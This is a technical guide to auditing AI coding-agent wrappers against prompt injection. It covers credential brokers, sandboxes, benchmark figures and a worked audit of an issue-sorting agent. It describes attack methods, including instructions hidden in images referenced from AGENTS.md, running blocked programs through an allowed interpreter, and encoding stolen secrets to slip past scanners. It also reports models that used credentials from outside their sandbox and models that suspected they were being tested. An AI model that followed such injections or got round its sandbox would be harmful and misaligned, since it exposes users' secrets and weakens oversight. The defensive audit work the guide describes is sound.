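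The ranking is reasonable for a developer's laptop, where blocking the routes out is easier than finding every secret. The issue-sorting agent has few secrets and needs a public route out to do its job, so its team should treat the broker as mandatory too.

Products may implement only part of a control. Codex makes the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders read-only within a writable project, but OpenAI's list of protected paths doesn't include `AGENTS.md`, the file that a malicious library rewrote in NVIDIA's earlier test. A team using Codex should therefore protect that file separately.

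### Choosing and testing the controls

An auditor can test all four types of control with made-up secrets or an empty test account:

| Control | What it stops | What remains | Cost | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen copy after it expires | Misuse before then | A service to issue them, and failures in long jobs | Save a token for an empty test repository and try it after it should have expired |
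| Credential broker | Copying the secret from the agent's environment | Harmful requests that the rules permit, and theft from the broker | Delay, an extra process and rules for each service | Give the broker a made-up key for a server the team controls, then check that the server receives it and the agent's variables, files and logs don't contain it |
| Isolation | Access to secrets outside the boundary | Secrets inside it, and tools that run outside | Set-up work, and programs that lack files they need | Put a made-up secret outside the boundary and try to read it through every tool, hook and MCP server |
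| Network limits | Connections to unapproved hosts | Uploads to approved hosts | Failed downloads and a list to maintain | Send a made-up secret to a team server that isn't on the list, then to a test account at an approved service |

The upload to the approved service will probably succeed even if the team configured the network limits correctly. The auditor should record this as a route by which data can still leave and ask whether a broker could narrow it.

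The tests have to run under the same conditions as the agent's own actions. In Claude Code, commands that a person types at the `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so the auditor should ask the agent to run the tests. Codex has a `sandbox` command that runs a given command under Codex's restrictions, but this doesn't test MCP servers. The auditor also needs to repeat each blocked test without the restriction, because a misspelt file name or a server that is down would look like a successful defence.

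After the audit, the team can leave some planted credentials in place. Hartman recommends these "canary" credentials. No legitimate program should use them, so any attempt to use one triggers an alert. A canary should have no useful permissions, and the team has to make sure somebody receives the alert.

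## How much depends on the model and how much on the wrapper

A team can also choose a model that resists prompt injection better, and vendors publish test results that seem to show how much this would help. To use such a result, an auditor has to know which part of the risk it measures. For one path from an entry point to an effect point, the expected loss from each piece of text the agent reads is roughly a product of four factors:

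chance that the text is hostile × chance that the model proposes the harmful call × chance that the wrapper executes it × value within reach

Each chance is conditional on the event before it. For the issue-sorting agent, the chance of hostile text depends on who can post issues and how much anyone wants to attack the project. The chance of execution depends on the wrapper's code, and the value within reach depends on what `GITHUB_TOKEN` permits and which other systems an attacker can reach through it. Testing the model measures only the chance that it proposes the call.

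Even if the model rarely proposes a harmful call, the risk adds up over many exposures. Suppose the agent reads 50,000 issues over several years and 1% of them, or 500, are hostile. If the model proposes the harmful call in 2% of these and the wrapper runs whatever it proposes, the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − 0.98^500, or more than 99.99%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is still about 39%. To bring the chance below 1%, the team would need a rate of about one in 50,000.

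| Model proposes the call | Wrapper executes it | Chance of at least one success in 500 exposures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Always | Over 99.99% |
| 2% | 5% of the time | 39% |
| 0.1% | Always | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% of the time | 2.5% |
| Any rate | Never | 0% |

In this arithmetic, a wrapper that stops 95% of harmful calls has the same effect as a model that proposes them a twentieth as often. But a model's output varies from run to run, so testing can't show that its rate of harmful calls is zero, while a fixed rule in the wrapper gives the same answer every time. If the agent has no shell and no other way to run commands, an injected command can't run, however often the model proposes one. Gaps in the rules are just as consistent, so an attacker who finds the 5% of calls that get through can keep using them.

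### When attempts aren't independent

The formula assumes that exposures are independent, which is wrong if the attempts resemble one another. Suppose the 2% is an average over 50 hostile texts, of which one always works and 49 never do. An attacker who picks one text at random and posts it 500 times has a 2% chance of success, whereas the formula gives near certainty. An attacker who tries all 50 will find the text that works and can then use it against every agent with the same model and wrapper. Both attackers face the same 2% average, so an auditor can't tell from it how much an attacker gains by experimenting.

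Test results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, show this dependence. VentureBeat reports figures from the model's system card (a vendor's report on a model's tests). When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after eight attempts. In the test, it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. Some attacks were evidently much harder than others, and repeating the hard ones added few successes. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

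The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. That is a good result, but if attacks actually succeeded 1.5% of the time, 200 attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time, and at least one success in 500 independent exposures would be almost certain. The contrast with the graphical interface is more informative, because a team that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of giving the same model a browser.

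### What system cards measure

OpenAI distinguishes direct injection, where a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from indirect injection, where the hostile instructions arrive through a tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from August 2026 for the three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to generate attacks, succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attempts against Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

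*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct attacks and 97.13% robust to indirect ones, which means 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. If OpenAI's tests stayed the same, that rate is about a quarter lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but at least one of 500 independent indirect attacks would still almost certainly succeed.

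The indirect figure is the relevant one for most agents. Neither figure covers a wrapper that pastes an outsider's text into the user's message. The direct tests measure whether a user can override the developer's instructions, but an injected request to run a command may not conflict with any instruction.

Anthropic's models have also improved. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks, which change in response to earlier failures, succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tests against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. If these are rates per attempt, using Fable 5 lowers the chance of at least one success in 500 independent exposures from over 99.99% to 87%. The fivefold improvement is valuable, but it wouldn't justify giving the agent a production key.

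Good resistance to prompt injection doesn't imply good behaviour in general. According to Anthropic's system card from June 2026, Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, got the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test without an attacker in which Mythos 5 did badly. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios.

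The rate fell to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 within a few months. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. At 3.1%, Mythos 5.2 still used a credential or file from outside its sandbox in about 56 of 1,800 scenarios, although nobody had attacked it.

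Vendors also replace models quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) appeared on 7 October, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed less than six weeks later. An auditor should record the exact model version next to any rate, and shouldn't assume the rate holds for the next version or in another vendor's tests.

### Cheaper models and flagships

Mellafe Zuvic's audit of agent frameworks also drew on a sweep that ran the same kind of test on 27 models. Each scenario contained an injection that presented a dangerous action as necessary for the user's task. The injection counted as successful if the model issued the unauthorised call or revealed a planted string, and a sandbox prevented any real effect. The result is therefore an attempt rate, as the second factor in the formula requires.

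The 12 cheaper models, which a company might use for large volumes of routine work, attempted the unauthorised action at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagships. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted it every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Both groups had outliers with high rates, and the averages have no confidence intervals, so price is only a rough guide. Still, the difference is large enough that a team should repeat its security tests before switching an agent to a cheaper model.

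The wording of an attack can matter as much as the choice of model. In a separate set of paired tests, Mistral Large attempted the harmful action in 2.7% of cases when the injection was crude, but in 45.9% when the same request appeared to be part of the task. For Google's small Gemma 3 model, the rate rose from zero to 57.1%. A vendor that tested Gemma 3 only with crude injections could therefore have found no failures.

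Language may matter too. With Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, the more plausible wording raised the rate from 32% to 52% in English but lowered it from 24% to 4% in Spanish. Mellafe Zuvic warns that this may reflect trouble with the test's format, because the model ran in a compressed form and had to write its tool calls as plain text.

All the paired scenarios came from one author and lasted a single turn, so the exact rates may not hold for an agent that works for an hour. In another of Mellafe Zuvic's tests, the wrapper stopped two weak models from making an unauthorised payout. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air ran a simulated payment agent and received what looked like a routine update of a supplier's bank details. Both attempted the payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate, his checker for individual calls, denied every attempt because the account wasn't on its list of allowed accounts.

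### Six wrappers with the same model

The opposite experiment keeps the model fixed and changes the wrapper. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, did this in October 2026. (They are a different team from the one that built MiniScope.) They began with a survey of 40 wrappers for coding agents, 27 open-source and 13 closed-source, and looked for ten mechanisms in each:

- automatic approval of actions
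- network isolation
- lists of allowed commands
- lists of forbidden commands
- permissions for MCP tools
- filters for prompt injection
- limits on file paths
- a read-only mode
- activity logs
- project trust, which controls whether the wrapper loads a project's own settings and instructions

Two people and three language models rated each of the 400 combinations from source code and documentation. They confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 and was absent in 83, and couldn't tell for the other 112. Of the 205, 109 were opt-in, so they do nothing until a user turns them on. Those counts include automatic approval, which is a risk rather than a protection and ought to be off by default. Without it, 83 of 175 mechanisms, nearly half, were opt-in.

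Closed-source products were much harder to assess than open-source wrappers. The raters couldn't settle 53% of the closed-source combinations, compared with 16% of the open-source ones, and they couldn't determine whether any of the 13 closed products filtered prompt injections. Customers may have to test for a protection the vendor has never documented.

The experiment ran Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Qwen Code and the open-source agent gptme on the same model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a total of 2,500 trials. Each of the 23 coding tasks combined an honest request from the user with planted material that presented unauthorised actions as required steps. In one task, the user asks for a system that retries failed jobs, along with some maintenance and release work. The project's documents list emptying the job queue and uploading a build token among the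 required steps.

After each trial, programs checked the files, databases and network receivers to see which parts of the real task were complete and which attacks had taken effect. The attack success rate is the share of attack checks that came out positive, and utility is the same for the checks on the real task. Audit logs weren't part of the experiment, since they don't block anything. These are the totals for wrappers that could run both with and without a mechanism:

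| Mechanism | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Change in utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic approval | 29.2% | 95.6% | +18.3 points |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | −24.5 points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | −34.0 points |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | −1.5 points |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | +5.2 points |
| Path limits | 95.0% | 46.9% | +0.3 points |
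| MCP permissions | 82.2% | 54.2% | +0.5 points |
| Project trust | 75.3% | 40.3% | −20.0 points |
| Injection filter (gptme only) | 26.7% | 23.3% | −1.9 points |

Each mechanism was tested on its own tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the mechanisms. For instance, only 10 of 120 attack checks were positive without read-only mode, so it had little to prevent.

The automatic approval row roughly separates two of the risk factors. When the wrappers approved everything, 95.6% of the attacks took effect, so GLM-5.2 must have proposed nearly all of the harmful actions. When the wrappers asked for approval, 29.2% took effect with the same model and tasks. The approver was another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, so the 29.2% doesn't measure how well a tired developer would do.

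The wrappers differed widely even with the same approver. With approval prompts on, attack success was zero in Qwen Code and 81.7% in Codex, probably because the wrappers request approval for different actions and an approver can refuse only the actions sent to it. Qwen Code stopped every attack but failed half of the utility checks in doing so, whereas Gemini CLI kept attack success to 3.3% and still passed 94.6% of the checks. Turning on automatic approval in Gemini CLI was a very bad trade, because it gained 2.3 points of utility and raised attack success to 100%.

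The wrappers passed 162 fewer utility checks with network isolation on, and 161 of these required a network connection. In one task, the agent had to install a package from a public registry, and the installation also sent data to the attacker. Blocking all connections stopped both the installation and the leak. Allowing connections only to the registry might have stopped just the leak, but the researchers report no such comparison for this task. Read-only mode had a similar effect on utility, since most of the failed checks required the agent to change a file.

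Lists of forbidden commands did surprisingly well, given that a fixed list barely helped in the test of CapScope by Bouras and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the attacks. The attacks here involved deleting database tables and copying a signing key, which someone writing a list might anticipate, while the CapScope attacks used ordinary project commands. Utility rose because an agent that copied the key into its report also spoiled the report.

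A list of allowed commands has a different gap if it includes an interpreter, which can run other programs. In one trial, Qwen Code blocked an unauthorised checking program, and the agent then ran it through Python, which was on the list. The agent didn't need the program, since it completed the task without it in another trial. An auditor who finds an interpreter on an allowlist should assume that the list permits any program the agent can write or find.

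The average of 46.9% for path limits isn't close to the result for any single wrapper. With the limits on, attack success fell from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme, but stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and hardly changed in Qwen Code. The attacks used helper programs that wrote or deleted files outside the permitted folders. Codex's limit is part of its sandbox, so it also covers programs that a command starts. Claude Code's limit may cover only the wrapper's own file tools, which would leave such programs unrestricted. A product can therefore truthfully advertise "path restrictions" that don't stop a script.

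More than half the attacks still worked under MCP permissions, partly because tools that remained available could change protected data. Project trust reduced utility by 20 points, but only because Gemini CLI refused to start in an untrusted folder. In the other four wrappers, it reduced attack success from 75.8% to 50.4% without reducing utility. The filter in gptme looks for known injection phrases and adds a warning. Results with and without it differed by two checks out of 60, so there is no good evidence that it helped.

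Zhu and colleagues used one model, and another might have proposed fewer of the harmful actions. The 2,500 trials also covered only two to four tasks per mechanism. In the automatic approval test, 50 of the 60 attack checks for each wrapper came from the task with the retry system, which had five per trial while the other task had one. Several checks can depend on a single decision by the model. The direction of the largest effects is believable, but a team shouldn't expect the same percentages in its own projects.

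### Two scores for GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 was also one of the flagships in the 27-model sweep, where it attempted the unauthorised action in only 8.7% of cases. In HarnessSecurity-Bench, 95.6% of the attacks took effect with automatic approval. A wrapper that runs whatever the model proposes can't explain the difference, because it doesn't add harmful calls. The model must have proposed harmful calls far more often in HarnessSecurity-Bench.

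The two experiments gave the model different material and tasks, and they counted results in different units. The sweep used short scenarios and counted those in which the model made an attempt. In HarnessSecurity-Bench, the model worked through a project over many steps for a user who wanted maintenance and release work done, and it read the false instructions in the project's own documents. Emptying a queue is a plausible part of that work, so the model had less reason to object. The longer task also gave it more chances to go wrong. HarnessSecurity-Bench counts checks, and a single trial may contain several.

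Dividing one rate by the other therefore doesn't give the wrapper's share of the risk. The 8.7% applies to GLM-5.2 with one set of texts, and nearly every attack could still have succeeded in the release process of a team that chose the model for that score. The score also doesn't measure what the wrapper does with a harmful call, which is why attack success with the same model ranged from zero to 100% across wrappers and settings.

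Neither study can show whether the model or the wrapper matters more, because the sweep used no commercial wrapper and HarnessSecurity-Bench used only one model. To find out for a particular agent, a team would have to run the same attacks on every combination of the models and wrappers it is considering.

### Ghostcommit

In July 2026, the ASSET Research Group, an academic team, tested combinations of models and coding tools with Ghostcommit, its name for an attack meant to make a coding agent leak a project's secrets. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), the attacker hides instructions in an image and mentions the image in the project's `AGENTS.md` file. An agent that later works on an unrelated task in the project may open the image and follow the instructions.

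According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the agents in Cursor and Google's Antigravity leaked secrets with several models, while Claude Code refused when running one of the same models. Human reviewers and text-only AI tools missed the injected instructions because they were in a picture. Secret scanners missed the leak because the agent had encoded the secrets as whole numbers.

NSFOCUS concludes that a tool's security boundaries matter more than the model's training. The results show that the same model can be safe in one tool and unsafe in another, but a refusal doesn't prove that the tool enforces a boundary. Wrappers give the model different instructions and label project files differently, so Claude Code may have made the model more suspicious without having any rule that would have blocked the leak. If so, the wrapper only made the model less likely to propose the call,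 and a better-disguised image might still succeed. A rule that kept the agent from reading the secrets would work however the attacker wrote the instructions.

A few refusals don't show that a tool is safe. An agent that leaks in a quarter of its runs would still complete ten runs without a leak about 6% of the time. A team that moves to a different coding tool should repeat its injection tests even if it keeps the same model.

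## An audit from start to finish

A competent engineer can audit a wrapper in eleven steps. Each step has a written output, so someone else can check the work or repeat it after a change.

| Step | Input | Action | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fix the version | The running agent | Record the versions of the wrapper, its libraries and the model, and save the settings | Version record |
| 2. List what runs | Version record, source code | Start the agent and watch which processes, tools and start-up files it uses | List of processes, tools and files |
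| 3. Find entry and effect points | That list, source code | Find where outside text gets in and where the wrapper acts | Two lists with line numbers |
| 4. List secrets | List of processes | Write down each secret's name and every process that holds it | Secrets table |
| 5. Record scopes | Secrets table, each service's settings | Look up what each secret permits and for how long | The same table with scopes |
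| 6. Compute reachable access | Scopes, entry points | Search the access graph | Systems that each entry point can affect |
| 7. Read the dispatch code | Effect points | Look for checks between parsing a call and running it | Entry-to-effect table |
| 8. Test | Entry-to-effect table | Try each path in a copy of the system | Test results |
| 9. Rank | Test results, reachable systems | Answer four questions about each path | Findings with severities |
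| 10. Fix | Findings | Change code, settings and credentials | New version |
| 11. Test again | New version, old tests | Repeat every test | New results and remaining risks |

This example audit covers the issue-sorting agent as its team first deployed it, with all five secrets, permission to write code and none of the repairs discussed so far. The agent, file names and line numbers are invented.

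### What runs and what it holds

A finding without a version number may be out of date before anyone reads it, as the change to Codex's default filter for secret names shows. So the auditor records the wrapper's Git hash, the full model version name and the job definition, and turns off automatic updates until the audit is over.

The auditor starts the agent and sees one long-running process, the wrapper, which loads its own settings and the project's `AGENTS.md` at start-up. The shell tool starts a child process for each command, and the comment tool starts GitHub's command-line program. The file reader is a function inside the wrapper.

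The secrets table lists names but not values, because more people will read the audit than are allowed to use the secrets. If two keys have the same name, the ID that the issuing service gives each key usually distinguishes them.

| Name | Holders | Permits | Lifetime | Needed for the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `MODEL_API_KEY` | Wrapper and all child processes | Paid requests to the model | Until someone revokes it | Yes |
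| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | The same | Reading and writing code and issues in one repository | Until the job ends | Yes, but not for writing code |
| `CLOUD_DEPLOY_KEY` | The same | Releasing software to the production servers | Until someone revokes it | No |
| `DATABASE_URL` | The same | Reading and changing customer records | Until someone changes the password | No |
| `CHAT_WEBHOOK` | The same | Posting to the team's chat | Until someone deletes the address | No |

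### The dispatch code

The wrapper's dispatch code, which turns the model's tool calls into actions, is short:

```
function dispatch(call):
    arguments = parse(call.arguments)     # line 63: checks types only
    write_log(call.name, arguments)       # line 64
    return tools[call.name](arguments)    # line 65: runs the tool
```

Line 64 could pass for a control in a hurried review, but a log entry can't stop a call. With this code and the search of the access graph, the auditor can fill in the entry-to-effect table:

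| Entry point | Who can write it | Effect point | Check that could block it | Reachable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue text (`prompt.py`, line 41) | Anyone with a GitHub account | Shell command (`shell.py`, line 18) | None | All five secrets, the code, and production storage through the nightly job |
| Issue text | The same | File read (`files.py`, line 27) | None | The wrapper's environment, which a comment can publish |
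| Issue text | The same | Comment (`comment.py`, line 12) | None | Every issue in the repository |
| `AGENTS.md` and source files (`prompt.py`, line 19) | Anyone whose change a maintainer accepts | All three tools | The maintainer's review | Everything above |

### A safe copy

The auditor tests these paths in a copy of the system, with permission from whoever owns each part. The copy has its own repository, its own versions of the automated jobs and an empty cloud account. Its secrets are made up, except for a working GitHub token for the test repository and, later, a model key with a low spending limit. The auditor also runs a receiver, a small web server that stands in for an attacker's machine and records every request it gets. A firewall should block connections to everything except these test services, because a forgotten setting may still point to the real database.

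Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed similar rules when they attacked seven MCP clients for *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. They worked on isolated local systems without real credentials and destroyed their malicious test servers afterwards.

### A stand-in for the model

The first tests don't use a language model. The auditor points the wrapper at a small program that answers in the format of the model's provider and always proposes the forbidden call:

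```
when the wrapper asks for the model's next output:
    if this is the first request of the test:
        return the forbidden tool call
    otherwise:
        save the request, which contains the tool's result
        return a final message, which ends the turn
```

The stand-in never refuses, so if the forbidden action doesn't happen, something outside the model stopped it. The result is also the same every time, so the team can run these tests automatically whenever somebody changes the wrapper. Mellafe Zuvic's test of LangChain used a fixed model output for the same reason.

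Each test of a forbidden call needs a matching test of a permitted one, such as trying to read a file inside the project folder after trying to read one outside it. If both reads fail, the wrapper is probably just broken rather than enforcing the permission.

The original wrapper runs every forbidden call. A shell command sends the made-up database address to the receiver. The file reader returns the wrapper's environment, and the comment tool posts on an issue unrelated to the one that started the job. To test the path to production, the stand-in uses the shell to add a harmless marker to the build script in the test repository. The auditor then starts the copy of the nightly job by hand and finds the marker in the empty cloud account.

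### The real model

Tests with the real model can reveal combinations of tools that the auditor didn't think of. They also show whether the agent still sorts issues properly, which tests with the stand-in can't show.

The auditor should report the model version, the number of different texts, the number of runs, how often the model proposed a forbidden call, and how often the wrapper ran one. Suppose the auditor posts five hostile issues 60 times each, the model proposes a forbidden call in 9 of the 300 runs, and the original wrapper runs all nine. The average success rate is 3%, but if all nine came from one text, that text worked 15% of the time. The audit should therefore list the results for each text.

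Reporting the number of runs matters even more when a test finds no failures. If none of *n* independent runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Twenty clean runs could still mean a failure rate of 14%, and 300 could mean 1%. This limit applies only to the texts used in the test.

### Ranking

The auditor ranks each path by four questions. Every path starts as critical, and some answers lower it to high, medium or low.

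| Question | No change | One level lower | Two levels lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can write the text? | Anyone | Only people the team has admitted | |
| Must a person act? | No, or only give a routine approval | Yes, and that person sees the harmful change | |
| What is reachable? | Secrets or other systems | Other items in the same project | Only the item the attacker posted |
| Can the team undo the harm? | No, or only in part | Yes, completely | |

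This is a rough rule, and a team may want to rate any path that could destroy data that has no backup high or above. But the rule avoids a problem with adding up points, which can rank a more damaging threat lower because it is hard to discover. Huang and colleagues scored threats with DREAD, which adds five scores of up to ten, including one for how easily an attacker could discover the weakness. "Data integrity issues" got ten for damage but zero for discoverability, for a total of 27.5. "Resource content poisoning" got eight for damage but a total of 36. A determined attacker has time to look for data integrity weaknesses, so being hard to find is a poor reason to fix them later.

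The four questions don't include the model's refusal rate. The 3% in the example describes only five texts that the auditor wrote. A stranger can post as many others as they like, and even a small chance per attempt adds up over hundreds of attempts. The team might also switch to a cheaper model, and a severity lowered because of the old model's refusal rate would then be wrong even though the wrapper hadn't changed. The team can use the rate to decide which of two critical paths to fix first, but shouldn't use it to downgrade either to medium.

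### Three findings

| Finding | Severity | Evidence | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A public issue can lead to shell commands and changes in production storage | Critical | The marker reached the test cloud account | Set `contents: read`, delete the shell tool and check the build script's history |
| 2. A public issue can make the agent publish its secrets | Critical | The file reader returned the made-up secrets, and the comment tool posted them | Remove three secrets, move the model key to a broker, and run the file reader in a separate process without secrets |
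| 3. A public issue can make the agent post any text on any issue | Medium | A comment appeared on an unrelated issue | Let the model choose only a label, and have separate code post it |

None of the answers lowers the severity of the first two findings. The team could replace a published key but couldn't get back customer records copied with it. The third finding drops two levels because comments stay within the project and the team can delete them. The path through `AGENTS.md` and the source files would be rated high, because a maintainer has to accept the change and can see the text. This path uses the same tools, so it needs no separate fix.

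The team makes the one-line permission change first because it takes a minute and closes the path through the nightly job. The deployment key is another way into production, so the team removes it the same day. Any stranger could have read the secrets since the agent went live, so the team also has to replace the four long-lived ones and check the services' logs for signs that someone used them.

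### The agent after the changes

The new dispatch code permits two actions:

```
function dispatch(call):
    if call.name is "read_file":
        path = resolve_links(call.arguments.path)
        if path is inside the project folder:
            return read_in_separate_process(path)
    if call.name is "classify":
        if call.arguments.label is in the fixed list:
            return save_label(call.arguments.label)
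    return refusal
```

The last line refuses any other call, including calls to misspelt tools, and an error anywhere must also count as a refusal. The `classify` tool has no argument for an issue number. Instead, a second job takes the number from the event that started the work, checks the label against the list again, and posts a comment with fixed wording.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
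| Tools | Shell, file reader, comments | File reader, `classify` |
| Secrets in the wrapper's process | Five | None |
| `MODEL_API_KEY` | Wrapper and all child processes | Broker under a separate account |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Wrapper and all child processes, with write access to code and issues | Read access for the step that downloads the code, and `issues: write` for the posting job |
| The other three secrets | Wrapper and all child processes | Gone from the agent's jobs, and replaced |
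| Worst result of a hostile issue | Changed production data, stolen customer records | A wrong label on that issue, and wasted model requests |

The auditor then repeats the tests:

| Test | Original wrapper | Repaired wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shell command that sends a made-up secret to the receiver | Secret arrives | Refused, no such tool |
| Read of a file outside the project folder | File returned | Refused |
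| Read of a link in the project folder that points outside it | File returned | Refused |
| Comment on a different issue | Posted | Refused, no such tool |
| Change to the build script, made directly with the agent job's token | Accepted | GitHub refuses |
| Permitted read of a source file | File returned | File returned |
| Permitted classification of the current issue | Posted | Posted by the second job |

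When the auditor repeats the 300 runs with the real model, the model may make about as many forbidden proposals as before, but the wrapper should execute none of them. The auditor also has the agent sort a set of ordinary issues and compares the labels with those from before the repair.

A stranger can still get their own issue mislabelled, or waste money by posting many long issues. Both risks are low-severity, and the team sets a daily limit on requests to control spending. The agent's choice of label can also leak information about what it has read. With four labels, it can reveal at most two bits each time it sorts an issue. That is very slow, but it is another reason to keep secrets out of the file reader's reach.

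### When to audit again

When there is a new tool, token, plugin, model or default setting, the auditor should repeat the audit steps it affects, which are usually not all of them. For a new token, the auditor updates the secrets table and searches the access graph again. For a new tool, the auditor adds a row to the entry-to-effect table and runs stand-in tests on the tool. For a plugin, the auditor does the same and checks what it loads at start-up. If only the model changes, the stand-in results still hold, so the auditor repeats only the runs with the real model. After a wrapper update, the auditor compares the new default settings with the saved ones, because release notes may not mention every change.

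A tool's instructions can change without an update. The US National Security Agency's information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a malicious MCP server presented harmless instructions at installation and replaced them after its second use. It then got the agent to reveal the user's WhatsApp messages. A wrapper can catch this by storing a hash of each tool description and blocking any changed description until someone has reviewed it.

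Other teams can also expand what the agent can do without changing the agent, for instance by creating a job that runs whenever someone labels an issue. The agent's own team is unlikely to hear of every such change, so it should also search the access graph again on a fixed schedule.

### Closed products

An auditor can't read the dispatch code of a closed product, but can record its version and settings, list its processes, plant fake secrets, and watch which files it opens and which machines it contacts. If the product accepts a custom address for its model, the stand-in test works as before.

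When the auditor has to work through the real model, a refusal can hide a missing check. The auditor can get around this by asking the agent, as the user, to open a harmless file that the settings are supposed to block. The model has little reason to refuse, and if the file opens, the product doesn't enforce that setting.

Otherwise, the results are hard to interpret, as Huang and colleagues' tests from November 2025 show. They connected each client to a server whose tools had malicious instructions in their descriptions, then made an ordinary request, such as adding two numbers. The four attacks were attempts to read private files, log the user's activity, create a disguised link and run a downloaded script. Of the 28 combinations of client and attack, they graded 16 safe, 7 partial and 5 unsafe, with four of the unsafe results in Cursor.

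The "safe" results had different causes. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a terminal, where the agent couldn't create such a link. Claude Desktop had permission to read the private files, but the model refused. For the coding agent Cline, the paper credits the model's refusal in one passage and a pattern detector in another, so even careful testers couldn't clearly separate the two from outside. Reading Cline's public code would have settled the question.

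An auditor's receiver should have an ordinary domain name. Cursor and Cline rejected downloads from `attacker.com` but, when explicitly told to, ran scripts from domains with less suspicious names.

The auditor can mark each control in a closed product as "observed", "documented" or "unknown", and rank the paths as if the unknown controls didn't exist. That may be unfair to a vendor with good undocumented protections, but the vendor can easily correct it by documenting them. Testing from outside also misses things, as Microsoft found with Claude Code's GitHub Action.

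### The NSA's advice on MCP

The NSA sheet is the most practical of the official documents for someone who builds a wrapper. It asks organisations to:

- put components with different levels of trust in separate zones
- send outgoing connections through a filtering proxy
- run tools in sandboxes with few privileges
- check each call's arguments against expected ranges and the context in which the tool will use them
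- log every call with its exact arguments and the identities involved
- keep an inventory of MCP tools with their versions
- scan the network for MCP servers that nobody approved

The check on arguments would have caught the third finding if the team took "context" to include the issue that started the job. Limiting the tools' privileges would have reduced the first two. Exact logs are useful after an attack, but if the team keeps them, the log server belongs in the secrets table.

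The sheet also recommends signing messages cryptographically. Signatures prevent messages from being forged or replayed, but they don't help with prompt injection, because the wrapper would sign an injected call like any other.

The NSA sheet mainly leaves out the audit itself. It has no inventory of secrets, no way to rank findings and no test procedure. It also covers only MCP, and the issue-sorting agent has no MCP servers, so a team could read the title, conclude that the advice doesn't apply, and leave the agent's shell unchecked.

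### OWASP's list

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the entries, which include goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution and memory poisoning. The list also comes with a principle of "least agency", which the security company Aikido explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Deleting the issue-sorting agent's shell applies this principle.

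The list gives teams common names for problems and helps them find problems they have missed. It might remind an auditor who has looked only at issue text to check memory files or messages between agents. But the categories describe parts of an attack, and one path can involve several. The first finding in the worked audit involves goal hijack, unexpected code execution and privilege abuse.

An OWASP category can also point to the wrong fix. The GitHub MCP leak was caused by an overly broad token, which fits identity and privilege abuse better than supply chain vulnerability. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises identity and privilege abuse as agents reusing, escalating or leaking the access they inherit. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, however, give the leak as an example of a supply chain vulnerability, which suggests checking where the server came from. An auditor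 should therefore trace the path first and add the OWASP labels afterwards for readers who know them.

### NIST's work on agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has several projects on agents, but none has yet produced a finished set of controls. In January 2026, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* asked for advice on the risks of combining a model's output with the functions of software, including harmful actions that a model takes without any attacker. The stand-in test covers those actions too, because it doesn't depend on why a model might propose the call.

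Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) followed in February with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They ask, among other questions, how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. The paper proposes software development as a possible use case but leaves out external agents from untrusted sources.

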